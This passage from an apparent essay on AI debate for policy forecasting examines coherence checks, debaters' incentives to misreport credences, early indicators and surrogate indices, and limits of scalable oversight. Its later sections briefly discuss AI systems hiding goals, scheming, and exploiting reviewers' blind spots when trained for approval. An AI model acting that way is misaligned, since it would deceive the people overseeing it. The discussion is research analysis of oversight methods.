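- Consequence: if one event implies another, the other must be at least as likely. An attack that costs $200 billion also costs more than $50 billion, so the debater must give an attack costing more than $50 billion at least 15%.
- Conditional probability: suppose the debater sees a 25% chance that, by 2030, someone releases an open-weight model able to carry out such an attack without expert help. If that happens, it puts the chance of the attack at 45%. It must then give a chance of 25% × 45%, or 11.25%, to both events happening.

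To measure a violation, Paleka and colleagues treat the credences as market prices and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If a debater gives the attack probability *a* and no attack probability *b*, that profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The profit is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. Credences of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing a check. Credences of 15% and 95% also add up to 110%, but the profit is 0.03, because this measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

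The researchers then tested whether less coherent forecasters were also less accurate. They ran language models from 2024 on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions written from news articles. The table shows the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier loss across forecasters. A positive figure means less coherent forecasters tended to make larger errors.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
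|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was therefore a much better guide than the negation check. Part of the correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both coherence and forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove violations of a check, the forecasts became more coherent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

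### Results on newer models

Simple coherence checks now catch fewer failures. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites. A year later, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of its models did very well on two basic coherence tests.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven recent models a harder test. In one type of question, a model saw an inspection log for a faulty machine and estimated the chance of some event. In separate conversations, it estimated the chance of each possible fault, and the chance of the event given each fault. Combining those answers should give the original estimate. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the combined answers came within 2 percentage points of it on average. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a judge can use a large gap as a sign that an answer may be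 less accurate. However, Potash's questions had exact answers that could be calculated from the information given, unlike F.

Stock-market forecasts are closer to F. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for the chances that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges. More coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). But longer-range forecasts were less coherent. A trader betting at the odds given by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B could guarantee a profit of about 0.2% of the amount staked on next-day forecasts, and 0.7% to 0.8% on forecasts for a single day two, five or ten years later.

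Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also made this model less coherent. A user's gut feeling that the probability was about 70% reduced its coherence even more. Debate transcripts are full of stray numbers and opinions like these.

Nearly all the incoherence disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put the 14 next-day questions to the model in a single prompt. A debater who can see its earlier answers can make later answers consistent with them without knowing any more about the future. A judge who wants a real test of coherence should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions.

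Training can also improve a model's results on some checks and worsen them on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced a forecasting model's violations by 15% overall but increased its negation violations by 46%.

### Coherent credences that are all wrong

A forecast can pass every check and still be inaccurate. Suppose two debaters give the following credences, where "capable model" means the open-weight model from the conditional check, released by 2030.

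| Event | Debater for the ban | Debater against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model | 25% | 10% |
| Attack, if there is a capable model | 45% | 5.5% |
| Attack, if there is not | 5% | 0.5% |
| Attack by 2035 | 15% | 1% |
| No attack by 2035 | 85% | 99% |

Both sets of probabilities are coherent. For the debater who favours the ban, 25% × 45% + 75% × 5% = 15%, and the other column adds up in the same way. Suppose the true chance of a capable model is 50%, and the true chances of an attack are 20% with one and 2% without. The overall chance of an attack is then 11%, so every number in the table is wrong. No coherence check could detect these errors or show which debater is closer to the truth.

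Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the negation check and two others by answering 50% to every question.

### What to report with the number

When two probabilities conflict, the reasons behind them can help show which one to change. Suppose a debater gives a 15% chance to an attack costing $200 billion and only a 10% chance to one costing more than $50 billion. Changing both to 12.5% would remove the contradiction but might make a good estimate less accurate. If the 15% comes from recent tests of AI models and the 10% from old insurance records, the judge has reason to trust one more than the other.

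In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web search. Moving its credences to the nearest coherent set reduced Brier loss by only 2.8%. A language model with no special training made them fully coherent but increased the loss by 4.0%. The best results came from a small model trained to reconcile forecasts by reading the reasons behind them. It reduced the loss by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasons. The questions had outcomes the model could learn from, so the study doesn't show that a judge could use reasons as well on F.

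The researchers required GPT-5.1 to list reasons for and against each event and the main uncertainties. A judge could ask for something similar. For F, a report might contain:

- The event: an attack that uses an open-weight model and costs at least $200 billion, by the end of 2035, if the government declines the ban. The debaters should also agree on what counts as using the model.
- The credence: 15%.
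- The range: 8% to 25%. The debater is 90% sure that its credence will be in this range a year from now.
- The reasons: the best arguments for a higher and a lower figure, such as the short lag in K and the rarity of such costly attacks.
- The evidence that would change it: 45% if someone releases a capable model by 2030, and 5% if nobody does.

The range helps the government decide whether to wait, though it would not change the expected loss of $30 billion, which depends only on the 15%. There is little reason to delay for more research if the credence is likely to stay between 14% and 16%, but more if it could soon fall to 3% or rise to 40%. The range should therefore have a stated meaning, as it does here. Friedman and colleagues note that intelligence reports often confuse the probability of a claim with confidence in the basis for it. These are different, since people can be very confident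 that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

If a debater states in advance what evidence would change its credence, it will find it harder to claim later that everything supports its case. The laws of probability also require that its possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is, average to today's 15%, so a debater who says that any finding would raise its credence should already have raised it.

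### Debaters who want to win

Proper scoring rules give a debater a reason to report honestly only if it wants a good expected score, but debaters are rewarded for winning. If everyone knows that the government will impose the ban once the probability reaches 10%, a debater rewarded for defending the ban will not report 9%, even if it believes 9%. Averaging the two debaters' reports makes the problem worse, because a debater that believes 15% has to report 29% to bring the average to 15% if its opponent reports 1%.

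Choosing the winner by Brier score in 2035 would not fix this, because even though the score is proper, a prize for the better score can reward debaters for misreporting their beliefs. If both think an attack has a 15% chance and one reports 15%, the other can report 14% and win if no attack happens, which both think is 85% likely. Each can gain by reporting a lower number than the other until both report 0%.

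Sempere and Lawsen found the same kind of incentive in simulated tournaments with five questions and 30 other players. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time when misreporting two. Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know, because rivals can use it, and this would undermine a judge's request for reasons.

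Models may also become overconfident just by arguing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates between ten language models and privately asked each model how likely it was to win. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, and in 62% of the debates both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their estimates rose to 57%. These were older models, and they were estimating their chance of winning, not the truth of a claim. Still, the results are a reason to ask for probabilities before the argument starts as well as after.

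Developers could also get credences from a system that gains nothing from either policy, and reward it with a proper score on questions whose outcomes arrive in time. A later section discusses whether honesty on those questions would carry over to F. F itself cannot be scored this month, so any reward for the system's credence in F must depend on how convincing the judge finds it.

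## The view that the judge should look at early indicators

Supporters of this view would give the judge something to check well before 2035. The debaters would look for an event that people can observe within a year or so and that should change a reasonable person's estimate of how likely an attack is. Each debater would commit in advance to the estimate it will give after each possible result.

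Suppose they choose the number of serious incidents in the first year after the government's decision. A serious incident is an attack that uses an open-weight model and costs more than $10 million, and 20 or more count as "many". The debater who favours a ban says there is a 55% chance of many incidents without one. It will put the chance of the $200 billion attack in F at 24% if there are many incidents and at 4% if there are few. These figures are invented, like those in F, and their weighted average is the same forecast: 55% × 24% + 45% × 4% = 15%.

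### Why commit in advance

Debaters who have recorded their figures will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Early indicators also give developers something to train on, because they can use a proper scoring rule to score the 55% within a year, rather than waiting until 2035 to score the 15%.

The government must decide this month, before anyone can count the incidents, but it can plan to revisit its decision. Suppose officials value the loss to open research at $12 billion, and expect a ban to remove about a third of the risk whenever they impose it. Today the ban would remove 5 percentage points of risk, which is worth $10 billion, so they decline it. After a year with many incidents, it would remove 8 points, worth $16 billion, and they should impose it. After a year with few, the reduction would be worth less than $3 billion. The number of incidents is a useful indicator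 because it could change their decision. The main drawback of waiting is that any weights published during the year stay public.

### How to measure the value of a question

Some indicators would change a forecast much more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, measures this with a quantity it calls the value of information. Let *p* be the current credence in the distant event, and *q* the credence after learning the answer to a nearer question. The size of the change is

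*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of the question is the average of *D* over its possible answers, weighted by the probability the forecaster gives each one. For the incident question, *D* is 0.028 after many incidents and 0.064 after few, so the value is 55% × 0.028 + 45% × 0.064, or about 0.044.

This is also how much the forecaster expects the answer to reduce its logarithmic loss. A debater who honestly reports 15% expects a loss of 0.42. Knowing the outcome in advance would remove all of that loss, and the answer to the incident question removes about 10% of it on average.

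A question about a dramatic event can be worth much less. Suppose there is a 1% chance that criminals use an open-weight model to shut down a national power grid next year, and that this would raise the debater's credence from 15% to 60%. The question is worth only 1.3% of the crystal ball, because the answer will almost certainly be no, and a no would barely change the debater's credence.

### Conditional trees

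Good indicators are hard to think of. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of getting them from experts. The distant question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. The interviewee then repeated this for two later dates, each time building on the events already chosen. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and ends in probabilities for the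 distant outcome.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all of them, which helped narrow the list, and then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. For comparison, seven or eight of them also rated ten AI questions that were popular on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows some results, as a share of the value of a crystal ball.

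| Question | Origin | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years before 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence? | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
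| Who will win a well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test? | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 interview questions that reached this stage were more informative than any of the ten popular questions.

The comparison was not hard to win, since people on forecasting sites often choose questions simply because they find them interesting. The averages also hide large differences between forecasters. Every question had at least one forecaster who would learn little or nothing from it, and a single enthusiast could raise a question's average considerably. McCaslin and colleagues advise against putting much weight on the rankings.

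A more basic limitation is that the measure records how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. The incident question gets the same score even if the debater is wrong that a year with many incidents implies a 24% risk. The researchers suggest a follow-up study once questions begin to resolve in 2030. That would show whether the forecasters change their credences as they predicted, but the answer to the distant question would still be unknown.

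### How much disagreement an indicator can settle

The same institute also looked for indicators that would bring opponents' views closer together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven were sceptical about AI risk, including nine superforecasters from the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk, and most of them worked on AI safety or related research.

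The participants spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading background material, arguing online and holding video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and some of those who changed their forecasts credited news events rather than the discussions.

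The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible indicators, nearly all for 2030 or earlier, and made forecasts on the most promising. The best for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To measure its effect, Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. These are the figures for the pair in the middle of the ranking:

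| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe, after the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe, if there is no such finding | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

On average, the answer should narrow this gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. For this pair, the gap would narrow only if METR found nothing, because the concerned participant would then worry less. The alarming result would widen it. Some other indicators would widen the typical gap on average, and the one that would widen it most was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk.

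A good indicator may settle so little for several reasons. The first is arithmetic, since a sceptic who puts the danger at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, so almost any result will leave that sceptic far below 20%. People who disagree about the danger may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Given a question about an AI system that "resists being shut down", a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality. The two groups also cared about different things. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, and their lists of top indicators otherwise had nothing in common.

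Participants' forecasts were not always consistent about whether an indicator was good or bad news. One question was about two AI disasters, the second deadlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the chance of a later catastrophe at 37% if this happened. In a version that allowed about an hour, the figure was 17%, which was lower than if the disasters did not happen. Such disasters would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting. When a reader asked about a similar question, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the effect on governments as the main reason for the lower figure. A debater who expects a strong response could reasonably lower its credence in F after a bad year, so debaters should state whether "many incidents" includes the crackdown that might follow.

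F may be easier to settle than extinction by 2100, because its deadline is nearer and smaller attacks are a natural indicator. But the same pattern can occur. In the earlier example, the two debaters put the chance of an attack at 15% and 1%, a gap of 14 points. By their own estimates, the gap would shrink to 4.5 points if nobody releases a capable open-weight model by 2030. If somebody does, their estimates would move to 45% and 5.5%, and the judge would know more about the danger but have a larger disagreement to resolve, with a gap of 39.5 points.

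Participants made these forecasts soon after GPT-4 came out, and people today might choose better indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute also leaves open how much being right about AI in 2030 should count in favour of a group's forecast for 2100.

### The surrogate index

Indicators can also help with claims about what a policy would cause, such as C. Economists often want to know a policy's effect on outcomes that take many years to appear. For example, a school authority may want to know whether smaller classes will help more children finish high school, but so far it has only their test scores.

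Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, solve this by combining two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and shows how smaller classes change test scores. The second follows other children for longer and shows how test scores relate to finishing school. Let *S* be the proxy, here the test scores, and let *h*(*s*) be the expected long-run outcome for people whose proxy has the value *s*. This function is the surrogate index. The estimated effect of the policy is

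E[*h*(*S*) | policy] − E[*h*(*S*) | no policy],

where E stands for an average.

In the running example, the proxy is the number of incidents, *h*(many) is 24% and *h*(few) is 4%. Suppose the ban would cut the chance of many incidents from 55% to 29%. The risk of the large attack is then

- without the ban: 55% × 24% + 45% × 4% = 15%
- with the ban: 29% × 24% + 71% × 4% = 9.8%.

The ban lowers the risk by 5.2 percentage points, so C is true, though only just.

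A cruder method would be to assume that if the ban cuts the chance of many incidents by 47%, it also cuts the risk by 47%, to 7.9%. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a similar practice at technology companies, where analysts sometimes multiply the short-run effect on a measure by a conversion factor and treat the result as the long-run effect. In the example, the cruder method overstates the benefit because some risk remains even after a year with few incidents.

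The surrogate index depends on two main assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** the policy affects the long-run outcome only through the proxy. Once the judge knows how many incidents there were, learning whether there was a ban should not change the forecast.
- **Comparability:** the proxy has the same relationship to the outcome in the place where the policy applies as in the data used to work out *h*.

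The method also needs a fair comparison between people with and without the policy. This usually means a randomised experiment, which is not possible with a national ban.

The method has therefore replaced C with four smaller claims, the figures of 55%, 29%, 24% and 4%. The first year can provide evidence about either the 55% or the 29%, but not both, and a single outcome is weak evidence. The 24% and 4% are still forecasts for 2035. An economist would calculate them from past cases, but there is no record of $200 billion attacks, so the debaters have to supply the figures.

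### Tests against long-run results

Where long-run records exist, the index can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California, where a randomised experiment had followed people in four places for nine years. They set aside the long-run results from one place, Riverside. They used data from the other three to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment, ignoring who had received the training. They then predicted the programme's long-run effect in Riverside from the first 18 months of its data, and came close to the real result.

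The prediction was also more precise than the nine-year measurement, with a standard error 35% smaller. This can happen because many things besides training affect whether someone has a job nine years later, and the index leaves out much of that variation.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on revenue over 18 months. But when the researchers chose whom to target using early revenue alone, the results were not detectably better than those of the company's existing policy. The benefit came from learning how early outcomes related to later ones.

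Results from nine long-running randomised trials in development economics are more mixed. Surrogate estimates understated positive long-run effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, whichever prediction method researchers used. A likely reason is that the proxies missed some of the ways the programmes helped people.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of proxies that have matched long-run results in several studies. If six quarters of employment data predict the long-run effects of many training programmes, people can reasonably trust the same data for the next programme. Such a library could help with policies against ordinary fraud, which is common enough to provide records. For F, a library would have to start with smaller attacks, and the debaters would still disagree about whether the largest attacks follow the same pattern.

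### When a proxy misleads

A ban could lower the number of recorded incidents by making the use of open-weight models harder to detect. Criminals might share weights privately and hide which model they used, and victims might stop reporting attacks that involve illegal software. Suppose the ban has no effect on real incidents, so the chance of a year with many is still 55%, but investigators recognise only a few in 47% of those years. The chance of many recorded incidents then falls to 29%, the same as if the ban had worked. The surrogate index therefore gives a risk of 9.8%, although the true risk is still 15%.

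The mistake is in *h*. Without the ban, a year with few recorded incidents really is a quiet year, and implies a 4% risk. Under the ban, it may be a bad year that nobody noticed. The correct figure is

(45% × 4% + 26% × 24%) / 71% = 11.3%,

where 26% is the chance of a bad year that looks quiet. Surrogacy fails because the same record now means something different, depending on whether there is a ban.

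The debaters could not discover this by counting recorded incidents more carefully. Athey and colleagues point out that surrogacy cannot be tested when one data set lacks the long-run outcome and the other does not record who received the policy. Researchers can test it only if they have both pieces of information for the same people, as they did in California.

Hidden common causes can also distort the index. Countries with weak computer security may have both more small incidents and a higher risk of a large attack. If the 24% and 4% come from comparing such countries with better-defended ones, they partly measure the quality of the defences. A ban that reduced small incidents without improving the defences would then lower the risk of a large attack by less than the index implies. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for data with unobserved common causes,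 but that version also needs data on outcomes.

A proxy can even improve while the outcome gets worse. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if they also have frequent extra heartbeats, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. To test whether this saved lives, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already reduced. After an average of ten months, patients taking the drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those taking the placebo.

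The extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. A ban on open-weight models could have side effects too. Security researchers use these models to find and fix flaws, and if a ban stopped them, there might be fewer small incidents while the most important systems became easier to attack.

### When debaters choose the proxy

The economists in these studies wanted an accurate estimate, but debaters want to win. The debater for the ban might propose counting downloads of leading open-weight models, which a ban would probably reduce whether or not it made anyone safer. The opposing debater might propose counting all cyberattacks, most of which would happen without such models. The judge could easily check both measures but would learn little about C from them.

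If debaters must commit to an indicator before seeing the results, they cannot search the results for one that favours their side by luck. Suppose there are 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 10% chance of favouring the ban by luck. A debater that chose after seeing the results would find at least one favourable indicator 88% of the time. Committing in advance still does not stop a debater from picking a measure it knows is biased.

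The judge cannot screen out bad proxies just by asking how informative they are, because debaters can exaggerate this. In the example, the incident question was worth 10% of a crystal ball. If the debater claimed that many incidents would imply a 27% risk and few only 0.3%, its value would rise to about 22%. The two risks would still average 15% and pass the coherence checks described earlier. If the government has already declined the ban, the exaggeration would also make a bad first year seem a stronger reason to reverse that decision.

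Asking the opponent for its own figures would help. If the opponent also accepts that many incidents would raise the risk substantially, the judge has a better reason to use the question. But requiring both sides to agree on the proxy could leave the judge without one, because each debater can reject any indicator that might hurt its case. Even in the adversarial collaboration, where people were trying to cooperate, the questions that mattered most to one group often did not matter at all to the other.

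The judge could instead require several proxies that are unlikely to fail in the same way, such as recorded incidents, insurers' total losses from cyberattacks, and tests of what the latest open-weight models can do. If a ban only hid the use of these models, recorded incidents would fall but insurers' losses would not. Athey and colleagues also prefer to combine several measures, since together they are more likely to capture all the ways a policy works. They can calculate each measure's weight from its record of predicting the outcome. F has no such record, so if recorded incidents fall and insurers' losses do not, the judge has to decide which measure to rely on.

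## The view that such claims remain matters of judgment

Supporters of this view think that a judge's ruling on F or C is an opinion, however carefully the debaters have argued. They think the judge should report it as one and let the people accountable for the ban, such as ministers or legislators, decide how much to rely on it.

Their argument has five steps:

1. Developers separate factual claims from value claims because people can verify facts, whatever their values.
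2. Nobody can verify F or C before the judge must rule.
3. The judge must therefore settle them in some other way, by choosing which past cases to compare them with, what to assume before seeing any evidence, and how much weight to give each piece of evidence.
4. Nobody can verify these choices in time either, so they are matters of judgment.
5. A ruling from the factual branch presents these choices to the government as fact.

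If the argument is right, factual claims still rest on judgment that cannot be verified, and separating facts from values has only made that judgment harder to see.

### How judgment enters a forecast

Suppose the judge looks up the record and confirms that no cyberattack has cost $200 billion in the past 20 years. Turning this into a forecast for the nine years to the end of 2035 takes a rule. A standard one, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every possible yearly chance of an attack as equally likely. After *n* years without an attack, it puts the chance of at least one in the next *m* years at

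*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For a 20-year record, that is 9/30, or 30%. If the judge goes back 40 years, still with no such attack, it is 9/50, or 18%. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to yearly chances near 0% and 100%. With the 20-year record, it produces a forecast of about 17%.

All three calculations are correct. The debaters can argue about whether to count the late 1980s, when few businesses depended on computer networks, but the judge cannot look up the answer. F also covers only attacks that use an open-weight model, so the judge would have to reduce the figure again by an unknown share.

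C depends even more on the choice of comparison. A debater against the ban might cite US export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which did not stop it from spreading abroad, while a debater for the ban might cite controls on enriched uranium, which is still very hard to get. Model weights are easy to copy, like encryption software, but the most capable ones are expensive to produce, like enriched uranium. An official told only that the judge accepted C would not know that the ruling depended on which similarity the judge thought more important.

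### Fuzzy tasks

Researchers at UK AISI, including Irving, have described a similar problem in their own field. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI systems do the research meant to keep more capable AI systems safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this probability directly, because releasing the system to see what it does would be unsafe. Researchers have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about the system.

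Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a result that people can verify and experts agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people can reliably tell whether, say, a picture contains a bus even if they cannot define what makes the answer right. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that are hard to supervise, "for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

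The history of science has many examples of such flawed judgment. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Physicists corrected the error because they kept testing the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They add that AI safety researchers may not get the chance to correct an error, since one overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

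The paper is about safety research, so applying it to public policy is an inference. The two cases are alike in that feedback arrives too late for F and never arrives for C. But F has a clear criterion, whether the attack happens by 2035, and is fuzzy only because nobody can apply that criterion in time. A government can also repeal a ban that works badly, though it cannot recall weights that a developer has published. And the paper does not show that people's judgments about cyberattacks are systematically flawed rather than just uncertain.

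Even so, a judge has few ways to evaluate an argument for F except to think about it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this a "comparatively underpowered mode of evaluation" for conceptual research, where experiments help less. Training can make the weakness worse. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when developers reward a system for human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. A debater trained this way could learn which historical comparisons people find natural and use them whether or not they are good guides to the future.

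### What remains after breaking a claim down

Debate is meant to replace one hard question with several easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it can, but argue that some of the smaller questions will still need judgment. They give the example of experiments in which researchers train a model to have a known flaw so that they can study it. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about a different, more capable model. A wrong judgment can invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

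The same thing happens when the debaters break F into smaller claims. The judge can look up past attacks and test results, but most of the difficulty of F remains in the claim that they are a good guide to the next nine years.

Most existing versions of debate also assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each of the smallest questions. For hard judgments, Bowkis and colleagues expect that experts will often keep disagreeing even about these questions.

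### Evidence that overlaps

A judge could assess every piece of evidence correctly and still reach a badly wrong conclusion by combining the pieces wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is not scheming. If the judge treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong, and the risk is much higher than it looked.

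The size of this effect is easy to calculate for F. Suppose a judge starts out believing there is a 15% chance of an attack, then hears three arguments that the danger is greater: incidents are increasing, new models do better on hacking tests, and security specialists are worried. Each argument on its own would triple the odds, which are the chance that the attack happens divided by the chance that it does not. The starting odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.

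| How the arguments are related | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 83% |
| They partly overlap | 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2 | 56% |
| They are one argument repeated | 3 | 35% |

At 83%, the expected loss from a $200 billion attack is about $165 billion, and at 35% it is about $69 billion. The judge may fully agree with all three arguments in both cases. The difference depends on how much the second and third arguments add for someone who already knows the first. The specialists' worry adds very little if it rests on the first two arguments.

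Some overlaps are easy to find, such as two reports that cite the same insurer's figures. Others are harder to find because people and AI systems can share assumptions without stating them. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of overlap: AI systems with the same weights or training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research with the same methods. They add that a group of findings can be connected even when no two of them are. For example, given two coin tosses and the statement that they match, any one of the three gives no information about any other, but any two determine the third. A judge who checked F's evidence only in pairs would miss such a connection.

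According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine probabilities that overlap. Debate originally avoided this problem by treating an argument as a deduction, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. Prover-estimator debate asks the estimator how likely subclaims are to be true together, but a person judges only one subclaim at the end, so nobody checks that estimate. The method's stability condition favours arguments that can withstand overlapping errors, but it does not show how much the errors overlap.

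One way around the problem is to use less evidence. If an AI system picked the two or three most important studies, a judge would have fewer connections to consider but would have to trust the system's choice. Another way is to use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram used in safety engineering to record which findings depend on which others, and how strongly. The debaters would then have to state their assumptions about overlap, which is useful in itself. However, someone would still have to supply a number for the strength of each connection, and for an unprecedented attack those numbers would be judgments too.

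### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the factual branch can begin by rejecting the first step. Michael separated facts from values because people can agree on norms for truthfulness even when they cannot verify every claim. Two historians with opposite politics can share standards for judging evidence about a lost document that nobody will ever find. This is a good reason to keep F and C apart from V, but it does not show that shared standards will settle F and C. Two people who respect the record of past attacks and calculate correctly can still reach estimates of 30% and 18%, because their standards do not specify how many years to count.

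A second reply is that F and C, unlike V, have true answers, even if nobody knows them yet. Some people can therefore forecast them better than others, and a skilled forecaster's 15% should not be treated as a preference. Supporters of the view can accept this. They need only claim that nobody can check the ruling in time, and that the government should know this when it relies on the ruling.

The people who receive the question may not handle it better than the judge. An official who dislikes the ban can count 40 years of history instead of 20, and nobody can prove the choice wrong. Supporters answer that officials, unlike a debate judge, are accountable. But voters cannot check a forecast for 2035 any sooner than the judge can, and by then most of the officials will have left office. Accountability therefore gives officials a reason to explain their decision now, but much less reason to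 get the probability right.

Bowkis and colleagues themselves offer a third reply, that breaking a claim down is still useful if each part is easier for people to judge correctly than the whole. They regard it as an open question how often this holds in safety research, and nobody has settled it for policy forecasts either.

Breaking a claim into easier parts may also not be enough. Suppose a claim F and all its subclaims are true, and a judge would accept F as a whole 60% of the time but each subclaim 80% of the time. If F needs all five of its subclaims to hold, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will accept F only 33% of the time, down from 60%. If F needs only two of three subclaims, the figure rises to 90%, or to 80% if the judge's errors on the three always occur together. Whether the breakdown helps therefore depends on how easy the parts are, how they combine, and how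 much the judge's errors overlap.

Researchers could test some of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking AI systems to predict sets of related events, to see whether they combine the probabilities correctly. They also suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, to measure how much a method such as debate helps the non-experts. For F, though, no expert already knows the answer.

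### Declining to rule

If nobody can verify a ruling on F, the judge could decline to give one. This is hard to build into a training method, because the system has to learn when to decline. Irving (2025) sketches a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of some typical set of questions incorrectly, and that nobody knows which ones.

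In his protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to defeat her. Before they start, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a share ε of the typical questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of human errors no larger than ε.

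Suppose ε is 1%, and questions about how AI will change cyberattacks make up 0.1% of the typical set. Bob can mark all of them and still have nine-tenths of his allowance left. Alice then cannot establish F if her argument depends on any of these questions. Bob could defeat her the same way if she argued that F was false, so the judge would return no verdict.

Bob's rule would have to cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write out. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. When a question comes up, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject it, and resets him each time so that he cannot adapt to what has happened since. The judge also tests Cliff on a sample of typical questions to make sure he does not reject too many. Irving notes that Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, which might be very hard.

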